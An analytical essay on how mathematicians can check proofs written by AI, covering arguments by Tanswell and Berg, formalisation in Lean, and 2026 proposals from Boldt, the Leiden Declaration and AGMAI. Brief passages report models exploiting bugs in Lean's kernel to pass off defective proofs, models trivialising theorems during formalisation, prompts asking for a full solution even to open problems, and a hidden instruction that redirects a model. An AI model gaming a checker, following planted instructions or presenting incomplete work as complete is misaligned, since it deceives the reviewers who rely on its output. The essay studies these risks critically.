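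Some mistakes from 2026 do resemble quus. An AI system that treats the $\Phi^4$ measure as equivalent to the free field is right in two dimensions and wrong in three. But the error occurs where a familiar fact stops being true, which gives a reviewer an idea of where to look, and students make mistakes of the same kind. An arbitrary error, such as a sum that fails only on line 1389, would give no such clue.

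### The author's concepts and the reader's

A reader checks a proof with their own concepts. Suppose a model has learned quus instead of addition, and every sum in its proof stays below $n$. Each line is true of ordinary addition, so the proof is valid whatever the model has learned. If one sum goes above $n$, that line is false, and a reader who checks it can find the mistake. In both cases, the reader only needs to know what the text means in ordinary mathematical language.

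The author isn't part of Easwaran's criterion either, and Tanswell and Berg accept that AI-written proofs of ordinary length are transferable and that it "would seem reasonable" to treat a properly checked AI proof like any other. The first argument is therefore a reason not to trust an AI-written proof until somebody has read it, after which trust depends on how well it was checked.

What the author meant by a term matters when the text is incomplete. The June referees had to guess what one system meant by "admissible". A human author can explain what they had in mind, but a model asked the same question may choose a new meaning that doesn't match the original proof. It is therefore safer for the reviewer to state how they read the term and base the verdict on that reading.

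### The reverse centaur

The second argument uses the writer Cory Doctorow's term *reverse centaur*. A *centaur* is a person helped by a machine, such as a chess grandmaster who trains with a computer. A *reverse centaur* is a person who helps a machine, such as a driver who watches a self-driving car and has to take over if it makes a mistake. Someone who checks a model's proof is in the same position as that driver.

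Tanswell and Berg give several reasons why AI-written proofs are hard for people to check. People are poor at staying alert for rare, unpredictable errors. Mathematicians have learned where other people tend to go wrong, but a model can go wrong anywhere, including in standard phrases that no competent mathematician would get wrong. Readers also trust authors to write in good faith, and a model's fluent text seems to deserve the same trust. Better models would make checking even harder, because errors would be rarer.

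This last point is plausible, but harder checking doesn't necessarily lead to more accepted errors. Suppose that 30 of every 100 proofs are flawed and a reader misses 20% of the flawed ones, so 6 get through. Later, only 1 in 100 is flawed, but the reader, now bored, misses 60% of the flawed ones. On average, 0.6 flawed proofs per 100 get through. The reader would accept as many flawed proofs as before only if there were ten times as many proofs to check. That could happen, because inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce, as Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford says in the Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

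Tanswell and Berg could reply that their concern is the kind of justification a proof gives, not the number of errors. But a proof that is hard to check can still convince an expert who works through every step. Human referees also miss errors, and mathematicians still treat the proofs that referees approve as proofs. Their argument is therefore stronger as a case that AI-written proofs need more work from the reader than as a case that checking can't justify them.

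Even if errors can be anywhere, a reviewer can still look first at the hardest steps, where the June answers tended to be vaguest. Routine calculations need checking too, since a wrong sign invalidated one of the October manuscripts.

Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that their claim about human vigilance is empirical and too general to test directly. Researchers could test a narrower version by giving mathematicians the same flawed proofs, telling half of them that a colleague wrote the proofs and the other half that a model did, and comparing how many flaws each group finds. A second experiment could compare flawed proofs that people and models actually wrote. Tanswell and Berg cite no experiment of either kind.

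### Deciding where to look without a reputation

The professors in Weber's study gave trusted colleagues the benefit of the doubt when a step looked strange. When a step in an AI-written proof looks strange, the reader has no good reason to assume either that it is correct or that it is a mistake, so the reader has to reconstruct the step or report it as open.

Modular reading is also riskier with an AI-written proof, because a model may take the main idea from the literature and still get the details wrong. So the reader has to use the proof's structure to decide where to look.

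An unknown human author presents much the same difficulty. An AI system could also build a reputation, but only if its developer identifies which version wrote each proof and reports failures as well as successes. Even then, a good record in combinatorics would be weak evidence about its proofs in topology.

### Whether formal proofs solve the problem

Tanswell and Berg argue that even if a proof assistant, which doesn't get bored, does the checking, someone still ends up as a reverse centaur. A language model has to translate the proof into formal language first, and it can introduce errors in many ways, so a proof may be valid even if the proof assistant rejects the translation. Acceptance is better evidence, but the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in the text that makes the model formalise an easier theorem.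 A person has to check for all this, and formal proofs are hard to read.

This reply overstates how much a person has to read. No hidden instruction can make Lean's kernel skip a step, so a person needs to read only the theorem's statement, definitions and axioms. Formalisation also answers much of the rule-following argument, because Lean's library fixes what addition means. A model that used quus would have to define it in the file, where a reader could find the definition.

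So formal proofs answer the second argument when the question is whether the theorem is true, though the reader must still check the definitions. That can be a lot of work, as the definitions for the Navier–Stokes theorem show, and misleading names in Lean can deceive a reader as easily as fluent prose can. The second argument still applies when the question is whether the accompanying text is a proof, because the Lean proof may prove the theorem in a different way.

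The kernel isn't infallible either. Boldt notes that language models have found bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that let them pass off defective proofs as correct. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one such bug on 1 August 2026. Tanswell and Berg quote Kevin Buzzard's remark that "you can choose your level of paranoia", and a worried reader can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

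The October withdrawals provide a little evidence about how much formalisation helps. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs. But about 58% of the main results had no Lean proof, so three manuscripts picked at random would all lack one about one time in five.

### Proposals to lighten the reader's work

Three documents from 2026 contain proposals that would shift some of this work from readers to authors. One is Boldt's article of 6 August, and another is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). A working group of 16 wrote the declaration after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The third is *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence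 (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published on 29 September. More than 600 mathematicians and others had replied to the group's survey beforehand. OpenAI had approached some of AGMAI's nine members about an external advisory board, and they set up this independent, unpaid group instead.

| | Boldt | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The human author writes one | Professional bodies might require a human description of the central arguments | A model rewrites the proof in the usual style, and the lab helps pay for people to understand it |
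| Method | The exact prompt, model version and guiding software | A section on the tools and computing resources used | The model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost |
| Formalisation | Required | Where feasible and appropriate | As far as possible, with a clear statement of what is missing |
| Responsible person | An author who understands every argument | The human authors alone | A mathematician who fully understands the paper, if there is one |

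A good explanation saves every reader from working out the same idea. If a person wrote it, it is also evidence that they reconstructed the key steps. But a smooth overview can hide a gap, so the reviewer still has to check the proof itself. Having a model rewrite the text adds another risk, because the model may change the argument or make a weak one more convincing without fixing it. AGMAI encourages labs to publish the original output too, which would let readers compare the versions.

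Boldt's requirement would also hold back every result that nobody yet understands, including correct ones. AGMAI proposes that labs be free to release such results but pay for the work of understanding them, with existing nonprofits distributing the money. Money may not be enough in fields where only a few people can read the proofs.

Publishing the prompts helps the reader less, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the prompt. Boldt wants them published mainly because prompting could otherwise become a secret art, as solving the cubic equation was in the sixteenth century. He praises OpenAI for publishing the two-page prompt behind its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July, although OpenAI didn't name the model version. Under that prompt, several agents worked on different approaches while others looked for mistakes. The output varies from run to run, but Boldt compares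 this to chemistry, where researchers describe their set-up even though chance affects the result.

A prompt can still help a reviewer. It shows whether the user stated the problem and its conventions correctly, which would have exposed some of Aletheia's misreadings. It also shows what the user asked the model to do when it was stuck. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October prompts included an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was open. A reviewer who knows this has less reason to assume that the model found no difficulty just because the proof looks complete.

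Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the specific prompts nor the computing time for each problem, though it said it had followed AGMAI's guidelines. Even with the prompts, outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment until OpenAI released the model.

The main objections to *formalisation* are cost and access. A lab can run many agents for hours, but a mathematician without such resources may have to spend months on the same task, particularly if Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions. Boldt would still require a formal proof, although he doesn't expect authors to meet the library's own standards, which takes specialised knowledge. The Leiden wording is more flexible, but an author can easily claim that formalisation wasn't feasible. The machine-readable links AGMAI suggests between the written and formal versions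 would be especially useful to reviewers. If OpenAI had provided accurate links for its Navier–Stokes proof, readers could have found the mismatched estimates more easily.

Disclosing AI use takes an author almost no effort, but a reader can't verify the disclosure, and it may hurt honest authors if it makes referees more suspicious of every step. A referee also can't tell where to look from a general statement that the author used AI. It would help more to say which lemmas came from a model and which of those a person has checked. Under the Leiden Declaration, reviewers who use AI should also disclose it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

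A *named responsible person* gives readers back some of what they lose when an AI system writes the proof, such as somebody to question. But people can put their names to proofs they haven't understood. Boldt therefore requires that the named person fully understand the proof, a stricter standard than mathematicians apply to some of their own work. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages by many authors, and no single person can check it all. For a long AI-written proof, several people could each take responsibility for a part, as long as somebody also checks how the parts fit together.

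Boldt anticipates the complaint that asking more of authors who use AI than of others is unfair. He replies that they do much less work, and that referees need protection from a flood of quickly made papers. The second reason is stronger, because an author's effort has no bearing on whether a proof is correct. The blogger profbachman objects more broadly, in *The Leiden Declaration*, that the declaration protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. He would prefer mathematicians to develop new standards for publication and for judging machine-generated results.

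None of these documents is binding on companies. AGMAI's first recommendation is that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. A week later, OpenAI published 722 results from such a model. In The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics, which has 752 members, accuses OpenAI of overlooking the central point of the advice.

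Journals and universities have more influence over individual authors, but they also need reviewers. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, acknowledges that many of its recommended changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. An editor can quickly see whether a paper comes with an explanation, a prompt and a Lean file, but a specialist still has to spend time judging whether the explanation is right and whether the Lean statement matches the theorem.
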